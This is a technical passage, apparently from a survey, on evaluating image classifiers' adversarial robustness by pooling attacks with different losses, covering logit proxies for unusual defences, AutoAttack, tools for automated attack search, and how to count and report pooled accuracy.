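Multiplying all the logits by 10 changes no prediction, but it changes some of the losses. Take a four-class example with logits 4, 3, 1 and 0, where the first class is correct and the third is the target:

| Loss | Original logits | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.36 | 0.000045 |
| Margin | −1 | −10 |
| Targeted | −3 | −30 |
| DLR | −0.33 | −0.33 |
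| Targeted DLR | −0.86 | −0.86 |

The margin and targeted losses grow tenfold, but PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the attack takes the same steps as before.

Multiplying the logits can change the search direction under cross-entropy, because it changes the relative weights of the wrong classes in the gradient. The second class has about 7 times the weight of the third on the original logits and about 485 million times after the multiplication, when both weights are tiny.

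The DLR loss keeps both its value and its gradient, but its denominator depends on the third logit. If that logit falls from 1 to 0 in the example, the loss rises from −0.33 to −0.25 while the gap between the top two classes stays at 1. An attack can therefore use part of its limited change to the picture to lower the third logit, which doesn't bring the picture closer to being misclassified.

In practice the benefit seems to outweigh this drawback. Croce and Hein ran each loss on 43 models with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The average accuracy was 54.00% under cross-entropy, 49.46% under the margin loss and 48.53% under DLR. Across all the versions of PGD they tried, the margin loss was up to 21 points weaker than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points stronger. Le and colleagues also found DLR stronger than cross-entropy on one network for each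 of three datasets. The gap was largest on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 28.85% under DLR and 33.55% under cross-entropy.

Cross-entropy still belongs in the pool. Croce and Hein kept it in AutoAttack partly because it gave the best results on randomised defences. It is also useful for diagnosis, because if it does far worse than DLR, the scale of the logits is a likely cause.

### Logit proxies

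Some defences do not classify by the highest logit, or they compute their logits in a way that blocks the gradient. The evaluator then needs a logit proxy, a differentiable score used in place of the logits. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and found that many of the original evaluations had used a loss that poorly predicted whether an attack would succeed. They call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a search that finds the highest possible loss can end at an image that the defence classifies correctly.

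#### A majority vote

EMPIR, one of the 13 defences, combines three networks that store their numbers with different precision and outputs the class that most of them choose. A vote changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Tramèr and colleagues therefore averaged the three networks' class probabilities and ran PGD on the cross-entropy of the average.

The average of the three networks' probabilities can favor a different class from the majority vote, which needs only two networks to agree. If two networks give a wrong class 0.51 and the true class 0.49, while the third gives the true class 0.99 and the wrong class 0.01, the wrong class wins the vote by two to one, but the true class leads the average by 0.66 to 0.34. If the two classes are swapped, the vote is correct and the average favors the wrong class.

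Tramèr and colleagues knew that this proxy was inconsistent but tried it first because it was simple. After 100 steps of the attack, the defence classified only 1.5% of pictures correctly under a limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. The defence's own evaluation had reported 13.5% under a limit of 0.1, about three times as large. The proxy probably sufficed because all three networks were weak, and an attack that can fool all of them doesn't need to ignore one.

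A more faithful loss for a chosen wrong class $t$ is the second largest of the three networks' margins, where a network's margin is its logit for $t$ minus its highest other logit. This loss is positive exactly when at least two networks vote for $t$. It misses only the errors that arise when all three networks disagree and a tie-breaking rule decides. A stronger loss of this kind might break some of the remaining 1.5%.

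#### Distances to stored centres

Another of the 13 defences trains a network $g$ that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and it stores one fixed centre $\mu_i$ for each class. It outputs the class with the nearest centre. The defence defines its logits as the negative distances,

$$z_i(x) = -\lVert g(x) - \mu_i \rVert_2 .$$

These logits match the decision rule exactly, because the nearest centre has the highest logit. But the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, and gaps that large make the gradient of cross-entropy round to zero.

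Tramèr and colleagues first divided the logits by a large constant, which lowered the accuracy only from 24% to 18%. They then dropped softmax and cross-entropy and, for each wrong class $t$, searched for the picture that minimises

$$\lVert g(x') - \mu_t \rVert_2^2 .$$

This brought the accuracy below 0.5% at a limit of 0.031.

The fitted loss leaves out the distance to the true class's centre, $\mu_y$. A picture can therefore move closer to $\mu_t$ and still be closer to $\mu_y$. But if its distance to $\mu_t$ falls below half the distance between the two centres, $\mu_t$ must be the nearer one, and the search succeeds.

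A generic loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits did as well against this defence as the loss designed for it. Croce and Hein attacked a model trained with the same defence, which classified 93.52% of unaltered images correctly. Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 89.48% with cross-entropy, 0.49% with ordinary DLR and 0.00% with targeted DLR.

A similar defence compares the outputs of several networks with a stored code for each class. Its implementation took a logarithm, applied softmax and took another logarithm, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the first logarithm and the sigmoid before it, and switched to the margin loss. The sigmoid limits each output to between 0 and 1, which caps each network's influence, and the proxy lacks this cap. The defence's accuracy still fell from a reported 57% to under 20%. It fell below 5% when they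 attacked each of the nine wrong classes from five starting points and accepted a success at any step.

#### A detector that rejects inputs

If a defence uses a detector to reject suspicious inputs, an adversarial example must evade the detector as well as make the classifier err.

Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence with one detector per class. A base classifier picks a class, and only that class's detector decides whether to accept the picture. The attack in the defence's original evaluation first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the wrong-class detectors. That loss ignores which detector the defence consults, so the attack could raise the score of the "dog" detector while the classifier was predicting "truck".

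Their replacement chooses one wrong class $t$ and works in two stages. With $h_t$ for the score of that class's detector and $\kappa$ for a small positive constant, it maximises

$$L(x', t) = \begin{cases} z_t - \max_{i \neq t} z_i & \text{while this gap is below } \kappa, \\ h_t(x') & \text{afterwards.} \end{cases}$$

The attack runs once for every wrong class. With the detector set to reject 5% of unaltered pictures, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

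Some detectors reject pictures because an ordinary attack has made the classifier too confident about them. One defence in the study checks how the logits respond to random noise, and pictures made with PGD fail the check because their confidence is abnormally high. Tramèr and colleagues instead matched the altered picture's logits to those of an unaltered picture from another class, by minimising the squared distance between them. Their loss does not include the noise check, and the attack relies on ordinary-looking logits to pass it. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the pictures in its simpler setting. When they averaged the matching loss over random noise, the detector caught none.

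#### A step without a gradient

Some defences process the picture with a step that has no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression. The usual remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018. The attack runs the real step when it computes the prediction but uses a smooth replacement when it computes the gradient. The simplest replacement is the identity, which passes the gradient through unchanged and so leaves out how the real step affects small changes in the picture.

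The choice of replacement can matter a lot. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) compared three replacements on a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of on/off flags. The same 50-step attack reduced accuracy to 18.5% with the identity, 8.9% with a simple learned layer and 3.7% with a small learned network. For JPEG compression, the identity worked best. An evaluator can try all three with little compute.

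### The full defence decides what counts

Whatever proxy guides the search, the evaluator must run each candidate image through the complete defence, including its real vote, detector and non-differentiable steps, and count a success only if that defence makes an error. A poor proxy can then make the pool miss adversarial examples but can't add false ones.

The rule also affects when an attack should stop. In the voting example, the average can reach the wrong class while the vote is still correct, so a search that ends at that point stops too early. The vote can also change first, and a search that checks only the average may then move past the adversarial example. Checking the full defence after every step avoids both problems but takes extra computation when the defence is slow.

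### Searching for losses automatically

Finding the right loss by hand takes an expert's time. Yao and colleagues automated part of this work in a tool called A³, which builds attacks from a menu of components. Each loss combines three choices:

- The basic formula is cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR, the negative score of the true class, or the logit-matching distance.
- The attack can be untargeted, aim at the $n$ most probable wrong classes, or maximise the difference between a targeted and an untargeted loss.
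- The formula can use logits or probabilities, except that cross-entropy always uses probabilities.

The tool also varies the search method, the number of steps and other settings. First it tests which layers of the network to remove or to replace on the backward pass. It then builds a sequence of three attacks. For each attack, it tries 64 candidates on 100 pictures, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of pictures and repeats until one candidate remains. Before choosing the next attack, it discards every picture that the earlier ones have broken, so a candidate scores well only if it breaks new pictures. The tool uses the modified network only to generate the pictures, and tests them on the original defence.

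Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 defences. On ten of them, A³ found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the images. The largest gain was on a defence with a detector, where accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack, 39.54% under three attacks found by A³, and 26.87% under a sequence of eight. One of the three used the margin loss on probabilities, which resembles the objective that the defence's designers wrote by hand for their own attack.

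On the other 14 defences, accuracy was similar and the attacks typically ran twice as fast, not counting the time spent searching for them. On one leading model, the A³ attacks took 226 minutes and AutoAttack took 818, but finding the A³ attacks took another 761 minutes, so they save time only for someone who reuses them.

The first attack in each sequence ran on all the pictures, so it is a useful guide to which losses work. It used the margin loss on nine defences, the negative true-class score on six, DLR on five and cross-entropy on only two. On the remaining two, A³ selected an attack with its own built-in objective. Yao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training with cross-entropy may make a network more resistant to attacks that use that loss but more vulnerable to attacks that use others.

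Varied losses accounted for only part of the gains. When Yao and colleagues limited the search to two untargeted losses, the score fell by an average of 3.0 percentage points over one group of defences. In a separate test on the same group, tuning the settings of four standard attacks made them 5.5 points stronger on average than the best of the four with default settings.

### A few fitted losses or many generic ones

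The A³ results suggest that the right pool depends on the classifier's decision rule. On five leading adversarially trained models, which choose the class with the highest logit, A³ and AutoAttack differed by at most 0.08 percentage points, so a small generic pool is enough for those models. The large gains came mostly from defences with detectors, random steps or masked gradients.

A long list of generic attacks can make an unusual defence look stronger than it is. Tramèr and colleagues describe an ensemble defence whose designers had tested it with many attacks, several of them close variants of PGD. Such variants can all fail for the same reason, in this case too few steps. At a perturbation limit of 0.01, tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Raising the number of steps to 250 brought it to 10%, and three repeats brought it to 7%. Accuracy then fell to 0% after a few repeats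 of an attack that starts from a distant misclassified picture and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. An evaluator should therefore make sure that each attack has converged before adding another loss.

A fitted loss is only as good as the evaluator's understanding of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences, nearly all of which had come with an evaluation meant to be adaptive. Generic losses are worth keeping as well, since targeted DLR would have exposed the distance-based defence without any analysis. A reasonable order is to run the generic pool first, then write a loss for every part of the decision rule that the generic losses leave out, and keep each attack that breaks images the others don't.

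### Counting what a new member adds

An attack's own accuracy says little about its value to the pool. What matters is the number of pictures that it alone breaks:

$$u_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_{01}\big(x_i^{(j)}, y_i\big) \prod_{k \neq j} \Big(1 - \ell_{01}\big(x_i^{(k)}, y_i\big)\Big).$$

Here $u_j$ is the number of pictures that attack $j$ breaks and every other attack fails on. Removing attack $j$ raises the pooled accuracy by exactly $u_j / N$, where $N$ is the number of pictures tested. An attack that leaves 70% accuracy but breaks 50 pictures that no other attack breaks therefore adds more to the pool than one that leaves 50% accuracy but breaks no pictures that the others miss.

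Adding attacks to the pool can yield very few extra adversarial examples. Gowal and colleagues combined ordinary PGD, their targeted attack and a mixture of the two against a well-known CIFAR-10 defence. The targeted attack alone reduced accuracy to 53.07%, and all three together reduced it to 53.05%. On a test set of 10,000 images, the other two attacks added two adversarial examples.

An attack with a count of zero can still be useful, because its count may be zero only because another attack duplicates it. Suppose attack A breaks pictures 1 to 5, while attacks B and C both break pictures 4 to 8. B and C each have a count of zero, but removing both would lose pictures 6, 7 and 8. The evaluator should therefore remove one attack at a time and recount after each removal.

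If a new loss breaks some of the images that survived the other losses in the pool, that doesn't prove the new loss was responsible. Extra restarts of a loss already in the pool might have broken as many of them with the same computation.

A surprisingly large count is also suspect. Tramèr and colleagues examined one evaluation in which PGD succeeded on 8.5% of images with cross-entropy and on over 32% with the margin loss, although the two usually differ by a few points at most. The code had left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient. The size of the cross-entropy gradient varies by several orders of magnitude, so the attack barely changed images that the classifier labeled confidently. In that pool, the margin loss would have had a high count mainly because of the bug in the cross-entropy attack.

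## How is the pool run, counted and reported?

In a pooled evaluation, the evaluator fills in a table with one row for each test image and one column for each attack. Each cell records whether that attack made the defended classifier misclassify that image. The evaluator uses the columns to calculate accuracy under each attack and the rows to calculate pooled accuracy, so they have to keep the result for every image.

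### The procedure

1. Fix the classifier, the test images and the threat model, including the norm and size of the permitted change.
2. Classify the unaltered images. Mark those the defence already gets wrong as broken, and attack only the rest.
3. Run an attack with each loss.
4. Save the altered images that each attack produces.
5. Check that each saved image obeys the limit, then run it through the complete defence.
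6. Mark an image as broken if any permitted version of it makes the defence err.

The pooled accuracy is the number of unmarked images divided by the total number of test images, including those removed in step 2. The attack success rate is more ambiguous because, as Carlini and colleagues note, papers differ on whether the unaltered input must be classified correctly. Suppose a defended classifier misclassifies 10 of 100 images before any attack, and the attacks cause errors on another 45. The success rate is 50% if only the 90 attacked images are counted, or 55% if the initial errors count as successes. The robust accuracy is 45% either way.

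In step 3, each attack needs enough steps to converge. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) test for this in *Indicators of Attack Failure* by tracking the best loss found so far. If the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement, the attack probably needs more steps or a larger step size.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong because an attack can find an adversarial example and then fail to return it. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image of the search, even if only an earlier one had fooled the classifier. AutoAttack also discarded useful candidates, because it returned the unaltered image whenever it found no adversarial example. Some of those candidates might have worked on a different model, which matters when the evaluator attacks a logit proxy and then tests the results on the real defence.

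A wrapper around the classifier solves the first problem without changes to the attack code. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) uses one that monitors every call to the model and keeps the best adversarial example. It also identifies each image by a hash, a short code computed from the image's contents, so that results go in the right row even if attacks process the images in different orders. Mixing up rows would not change the accuracy under each attack, but it could make the pooled accuracy wrong.

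### An example with ten images

Suppose a defended classifier misclassifies image 10 before any attack. Attacks using loss A find adversarial examples for images 1 to 4, those using loss B for images 3 to 5, and those using loss C only for image 6.

| Images | Unaltered | Loss A | Loss B | Loss C | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | correct | wrong | correct | correct | broken |
| 3, 4 | correct | wrong | wrong | correct | broken |
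| 5 | correct | correct | wrong | correct | broken |
| 6 | correct | correct | correct | wrong | broken |
| 7, 8, 9 | correct | correct | correct | correct | robust |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | broken |
| **Accuracy** | 90% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 30% |

Only three of the ten images survive all the attacks, so the pooled accuracy is 30%, compared with a mean of 63% across the three attacks and 50% under the strongest single attack. Loss C is the weakest attack by far, but it still lowers the pooled accuracy by ten percentage points because only loss C finds an adversarial example for image 6.

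If a sorting error moved loss B's three successes to images 7, 8 and 9, the accuracy under loss B would still be 60%, but the pooled accuracy would fall to 10% because only image 5 would seem to survive.

### Attacking only the survivors

Once an attack has fooled the classifier on an image, further attacks can't change that image's result. Goodfellow therefore advises an attacker who wants the highest error rate to use no more computation on that image. The evaluator can run the attacks one loss at a time and pass only the images that haven't yet fooled the classifier to the next attack.

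In the example, running every loss on all nine correctly classified images takes 27 runs. Using the losses in the order A, B, C and dropping each image once it is misclassified takes nine runs for A, five for B and four for C, or 18 in total. The order C, B, A takes 22. Both orders leave images 7, 8 and 9 correctly classified, so the pooled accuracy is the same.

The order of the attacks does not affect the final count as long as each attack's result for an image is independent of the other images in the batch. Random starting points can break this condition, because removing images may change which random numbers the remaining images get. The count can then differ slightly by chance, unless the evaluator gives each image its own random seed.

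A sequential run understates how many images the later losses can break. Loss B breaks three images on its own but gets credit for only one if it runs after loss A. If B runs first, it gets credit for all three, and A's count falls from four to two.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, and *Less is More?*, by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, reports the results after each one. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD with cross-entropy broke 28.6% of 1,000 images, and targeted DLR raised the total to 32.2%. The last two attacks, FAB (which looks for the smallest change that causes an error) and Square Attack, broke no more images but used 78% of the queries (each query is one forward or backward pass through the network).

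FAB is a stronger attack than these figures could suggest. Croce and Hein also ran each attack alone, and on the most robust CIFAR-10 network in their 8/255 test, FAB reduced accuracy from 89.69% to 60.12%, compared with 59.54% for targeted DLR and 59.53% for the full pool. FAB broke almost 3,000 images by itself, but FAB and Square Attack together could have added at most one image to those that targeted DLR broke.

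An evaluator who only wants the pooled accuracy should run the losses in sequence. Measuring what each loss contributes requires running every loss on every correctly classified image. If that takes too much compute, the evaluator can estimate each loss's contribution from a random subset of the test set.

### What single-attack figures imply about the pool

Many evaluations publish only the accuracy under each attack, so readers can work out only a range for the pooled accuracy. Let $a_0$ be the accuracy on unaltered images, $a_j$ the accuracy under attack $j$, and $P$ the pooled accuracy.

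An image that survives the whole pool survives each attack in it, so $P$ can't exceed the lowest $a_j$. Attack $j$ breaks a share $a_0 - a_j$ of the test images. The share broken by at least one attack can't exceed the sum of these drops, and it equals the sum only if no two attacks break the same image. Together,

$$\max\Big(0,\; a_0 - \sum_{j}(a_0 - a_j)\Big) \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min_j a_j .$$

In the ten-image example, the drops are 40, 30 and 10 percentage points. The lower bound is therefore 90 − 80 = 10%, the upper bound is 90 − 40 = 50%, and the actual figure is 30%.

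Croce and Hein's results illustrate these bounds on real networks. One MNIST network classified 98.38% of unaltered images correctly, and the four attacks individually reduced its accuracy to 95.32%, 94.88%, 96.84% and 93.97%. The bounds on pooled accuracy are therefore 85.87% and 93.97%, and the measured value was 93.96%. On one CIFAR-10 network, the drops in accuracy added up to 176 points, so the lower bound was 0%. The upper bound was 29.10%, and the pooled accuracy was 26.93%.

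Both results are near the upper bound, so the attacks mostly broke the same images. The attacks may overlap less on another defence, and the lower bound is of little use once several attacks are strong.

### Three ways to report several attacks

Goodfellow compares three formats for reporting results. A many-attack table lists the error rate under each attack, and a worst-attack table adds the highest of those rates. A bundled result is the pooled error rate, which is one minus the pooled accuracy.

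He illustrates the first format with a defence that has error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. The third attack has defeated the defence, but the list could give the impression that the defence usually works. Adding the maximum error rate makes the failure obvious.

The maximum error rate across attacks can still be far too low when no single attack is strong. Goodfellow shows this with $n$ images and $n$ attacks, where attack $i$ breaks only image $i$ and no other attack breaks that image. The maximum error rate is then $1/n$, but the bundled error rate is 100%. With 100 images, reporting only the worst attack would give 99% accuracy for a defence that fails on every image. As $n$ grows, the gap between the two error rates approaches 100 percentage points.

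The maximum error rate across attacks equals the true error rate if a single attack finds an adversarial example for every image that has one. With bundling, it is enough that at least one attack in the pool succeeds on each such image, even if different images require different attacks.

Carlini and colleagues give another reason to report results per example. Without them, a comparison can end with one defence ahead under attack X and the other ahead under attack Y. Suppose defences P and Q both classify 90% of unaltered images correctly. Attack X reduces accuracy to 60% for P and 45% for Q, while attack Y reduces it to 40% for P and 55% for Q. The bounds allow a pooled accuracy of 10% to 40% for P and 10% to 45% for Q, so readers can't tell from these four figures which defence is more robust. They can tell from the results for each image, at least for these two attacks.

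### Errors that spoil the count

All attacks in a pool must share one threat model, so a change the defence was never meant to withstand can't count against it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 1.5 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value). Adversarial examples found under a different norm may show that the defence has limited practical value, but they do not refute the claim.

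The limit applies to the altered image, whatever attack produced it. An image from an $\ell_2$ attack can count in an $\ell_\infty$ pool with a limit of 8/255 if none of its colour values changed by more than 8/255. The gradient-free Square Attack also belongs in a pool for an attacker who knows the whole model, since such an attacker can run that attack too.

An evaluator can allow several norms by defining their combination in advance as a separate threat model. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) allowed CIFAR-10 changes within an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.03, an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 or an $\ell_1$ limit of 12, and took the worst result for each image.

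Nearly identical limits can also cause trouble. Some CIFAR-10 defences use 0.031 instead of 8/255, which is about 0.0314, and Croce and Hein list the two groups separately. If colour values must be whole numbers from 0 to 255, a limit of 0.031 permits a change of only 7, because a change of 8 slightly exceeds it.

Rounding pixel values to whole numbers can push an image over the limit. Under the 0.031 limit, an attack can raise a value from 100 to 107.9, but saving the result as an ordinary image file rounds it to 108, which exceeds that limit but is allowed under 8/255. Rounding can also undo the misclassification. The evaluator should either save the unrounded values or round first and then check both the limit and the prediction. In single precision, even unrounded values can exceed the limit by less than a ten-millionth, so the check needs a small stated tolerance.

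A pool must also refer to one set of weights. Training often produces several checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different times. If an attack breaks images 1 to 3 on one checkpoint and images 4 to 6 on another, marking all six as broken gives an accuracy that is too low for both. Altered images from another checkpoint can still serve as candidates if the evaluator tests them on the chosen one. The evaluator should keep the chosen checkpoint's file, because retraining may not reproduce the weights even with the same random seed.

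Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the total can change because computer arithmetic rounds after every addition. In single precision, adding 100 million, −100 million and 1 in that order gives 1. Adding the last two first gives −100 million after rounding, so the total is 0.

The order of addition can also change the predicted class of an image almost exactly on the decision boundary. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, ran a simple linear classifier 1,000 times on the same input. Its output varied by about a billionth in either direction, enough to change the class at the boundary. Some errors appeared as rarely as once in a thousand runs. None of the orders they tried changed the class farther from the boundary. They estimate that ignoring such effects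 can overstate the robustness of graph neural networks, which classify items from their connections to other items, by up to 4.6%.

Attacks that look for the smallest possible change are the most prone to this problem. FAB returns images on or very near the boundary, so Croce and Hein did not use it on most of the randomised defences they tested. For an ordinary classifier, the evaluator can let the attack go a little past the boundary and save the version with the largest margin loss. If the prediction still changes between runs, the evaluator should report how many runs had to misclassify the image for it to count as broken, but defences that add randomness on purpose need a separate rule.

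### What to publish

The main result is the pooled accuracy, together with the accuracy on unaltered images and the exact threat model. Results for each loss belong in a second table. In the ten-image example, it would look like this:

| Loss | Accuracy alone | Images broken | Images no other loss breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 2 |
| B | 60% | 3 | 1 |
| C | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| Pool | 30% | 6 | – |

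The last column adds up to only four because A and B both break images 3 and 4. Goodfellow thinks separate figures for each attack help detect gradient masking but aren't needed to judge how strong a defence is.

A report should give each attack's loss, code version, and number of steps, restarts and target classes, because the attack's name alone is not enough for others to repeat the test. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks by how close they came to the best result of all attacks combined, with 100% as a perfect match. In one ImageNet test, Auto-PGD scored 97% in one library, which used the DLR loss by default, and 39.1% in its original code, which used cross-entropy. In a CIFAR-10 test under an $\ell_1$ limit, the original code scored 90.9%, while another library's version scored about 26% because it made five random starts instead of one and ran out of queries.

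The evaluation should also report the total number of queries per image, because the number of steps can be misleading. A step usually takes one forward and one backward pass, but some implementations compute the gradients of two logits separately and need an extra backward pass.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses AutoAttack without FAB on a fixed random quarter of the test images, and reports accuracies about 0.5% higher than those on the public leaderboard. The paper attributes the difference to borderline images that survived its less compute-intensive attacks. Sampling could also explain a gap of that size for a single model. At 60% accuracy, a random quarter of 10,000 images gives a standard error of about 0.85 percentage points. Because the paper states its changes, readers can see that its figures are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

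Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, propose reporting the pooled result as a curve over all perturbation sizes. Each attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the evaluator keeps the smallest one found for each image. If attack $j$ needs a change of size $d_{ij}$ on image $i$, the pooled accuracy at limit $\varepsilon$ is

$$P(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\big\{\, i : \min_j d_{ij} > \varepsilon \,\big\},$$

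where # stands for the number of images that meet the condition. An image on which one loss needs a change of 9/255 and another needs 6/255 counts as robust at a limit of 5/255 and as broken at 8/255. The curve does not mix threat models, because each point on it has its own limit.

A curve is useful for comparing defences because their order can depend on the limit. When Scionis and colleagues varied the $\ell_2$ limit, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking. They also built pools for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, each extending the previous one. An evaluator can start with the smallest pool and extend it later without repeating work, and the measured accuracy can only stay the same or fall.

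The evaluator should publish the saved adversarial examples along with the weights and code. Carlini and colleagues ask for the model used in the evaluation and a simple command that runs the full defence on one input. Checking a saved example takes a single forward pass, even if finding it took thousands of queries. The list of surviving images is just as useful, because anyone with a new loss can attack only those images and update the pooled accuracy.

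## How much does pooling find, and can one strong attack match it?

For most adversarially trained classifiers, pooling lowers measured accuracy by only a few hundredths or tenths of a percentage point compared with the strongest attack in the pool, as long as that attack is a strong one. On defences with masked gradients or unusual decision rules, the extra drop can reach one or two points. A single well-designed attack can come within about 0.4 points of AutoAttack on ordinary networks, but the best of these attacks use several losses internally. Nearly all the measurements date from 2019 to 2024, so the networks tested are no longer current, but AutoAttack is still in use, as in Bunzel's 2026 comparison.

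### Twenty-two losses on five networks

The largest gain from pooling within one threat model comes from the 110-attack test by Xia and colleagues. Their 22 losses are cross-entropy, the margin loss, and two kinds of targeted loss for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. For any picture, one of the ten targets is its true class, so two of the 22 losses are useless.

They tested five networks with the same architecture, trained with standard adversarial training or one of four variants:

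| Training method | Cross-entropy only (5 attacks) | Strongest of the 110 attacks | All 110 pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 61.9% | 60.9% | 56.5% |
| TRADES (balances accuracy and robustness) | 62.2% | 62.1% | 56.4% |
| Bilateral (alters pictures and labels) | 61.6% | 60.7% | 55.8% |
| Instance-adaptive (separate limit for each picture) | 62.9% | 63.0% | 57.8% |
| Customised (separate label smoothing for each picture) | 62.5% | 61.3% | 56.4% |

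The other 21 losses lowered accuracy by 5.1 to 6.1 points, and accuracy under the full pool was 4.4 to 5.7 points lower than under the strongest single attack. With cross-entropy, the four attacks that transferred pictures from other models lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The published figures don't show how much the transferred pictures contributed for the other losses.

Part of the gain from pooling may come from weak individual searches. Xia and colleagues describe PGD with a step size equal to the perturbation limit divided by the number of steps. A pixel that starts at its original value then reaches the edge of its permitted range only if every step moves it the same way. If its first step is in the wrong direction, it can't reach the opposite edge in the steps that remain. If all 110 attacks used this setting, each one probably missed adversarial examples that a better search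 with the same loss would have found.

Adding attacks under an $\ell_1$ limit cut the surviving share to between 0.7% and 3.6% on the five networks. Most of that drop comes from giving the attacker a second norm, but the choice of loss also mattered among the $\ell_1$ attacks. The network with standard adversarial training classified 81.8% of unaltered pictures correctly. The $\ell_\infty$ pool broke 25.3% of the test pictures, and the strongest single $\ell_1$ attack broke 39.9%. Even if these two groups had no pictures in common, 16.6% would have survived. Only 3.5% did, so the remaining $\ell_1$ attacks must have broken at least another 13.1%.

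### What counts as one attack

A gain of about five points is much larger than the tenths of a point reported in most other studies. Part of the difference comes from how attacks are counted. Xia and colleagues treat a search for each target class as a separate attack. AutoAttack combines nine such searches into one member, so that member's accuracy already reflects much of the benefit of pooling.

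Results by Croce and Hein for untargeted and targeted DLR on three CIFAR-10 networks show how much the bundle contributes:

| Network | Untargeted DLR | Nine targets pooled | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 46.03% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| ResNet-50 from a public robustness library | 52.65% | 49.32% | 49.25% |
| Faster adversarial training | 46.64% | 43.22% | 43.21% |

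Pooling over target classes lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.4 points, and the other three members of AutoAttack then lowered it by at most another 0.24 points. Pooling therefore appears to matter a good deal only if targeted DLR is counted as nine attacks rather than one.

### Very long searches leave little for a pool

Gowal and colleagues pooled three attacks, giving each far more computation than a normal evaluation would: regular PGD with many restarts, MultiTargeted, and the mixture that adds the margin loss to the nine targets. Regular PGD and MultiTargeted each took 180,000 gradient steps per picture on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 million on MNIST. The mixture took about 11% more.

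| Network | Regular PGD | MultiTargeted | Mixture | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% | 88.18% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% | 44.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% | 53.05% |

Each test set has 10,000 pictures, so the pool found three adversarial examples on MNIST that the best single attack had missed, none on the first CIFAR-10 network, and two on the second. Gowal and colleagues conclude that the best attack misses only a handful of adversarial examples. This is true of the examples that the other two attacks found, but all three attacks follow gradients of closely related losses, so there could be other examples that all three miss.

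Even small differences between attacks can change a comparison of defences. Gowal and colleagues tested two versions of a large ImageNet network, one with extra blocks meant to remove adversarial noise. The version with the extra blocks looked more robust under regular PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

### What AutoAttack runs

Croce and Hein wanted a test that gives every evaluator the same result without tuning, so they fixed all the settings in advance. The four members are:

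1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in one run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, also with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes. At every step it treats the boundary between the true class and the target as flat and looks for the smallest change that crosses it.
4. Square Attack, a random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and sees only the classifier's scores.

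Croce and Hein identify the fixed step size of ordinary PGD as a common cause of failure, so Auto-PGD adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts with a step of twice the perturbation limit, which can move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. It checks its progress after 22 of the 100 steps and then at shorter and shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the last check. After each halving, it returns to the best image so far and searches more locally from there.

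Because FAB and Square Attack also search differently, AutoAttack's results can't isolate the effect of pooling losses.

### The re-test of published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, plus several randomised ones. On 48 of the 49, it measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The exception was a network whose designers had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 percentage points of their figure. The drop exceeded 10 points on 13 models and 30 points on eight.

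Most of that improvement came from better individual attacks. Targeted DLR alone gave a lower accuracy than the paper had reported on 45 of the 49 models, FAB on 39, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on 21 and Square Attack on 17. The largest drop among the CIFAR-10 networks was on one with a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%. FAB alone lowered that by 37.8 points, to 29.10%, and the full pool lowered it another 2.2 points, to 26.93%.

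Comparing the pool with its strongest member on every deterministic model gives the following distribution:

| Extra drop from pooling | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points or less | 33 |
| More than 0.1, less than 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.5 to 2.2 points | 8 |

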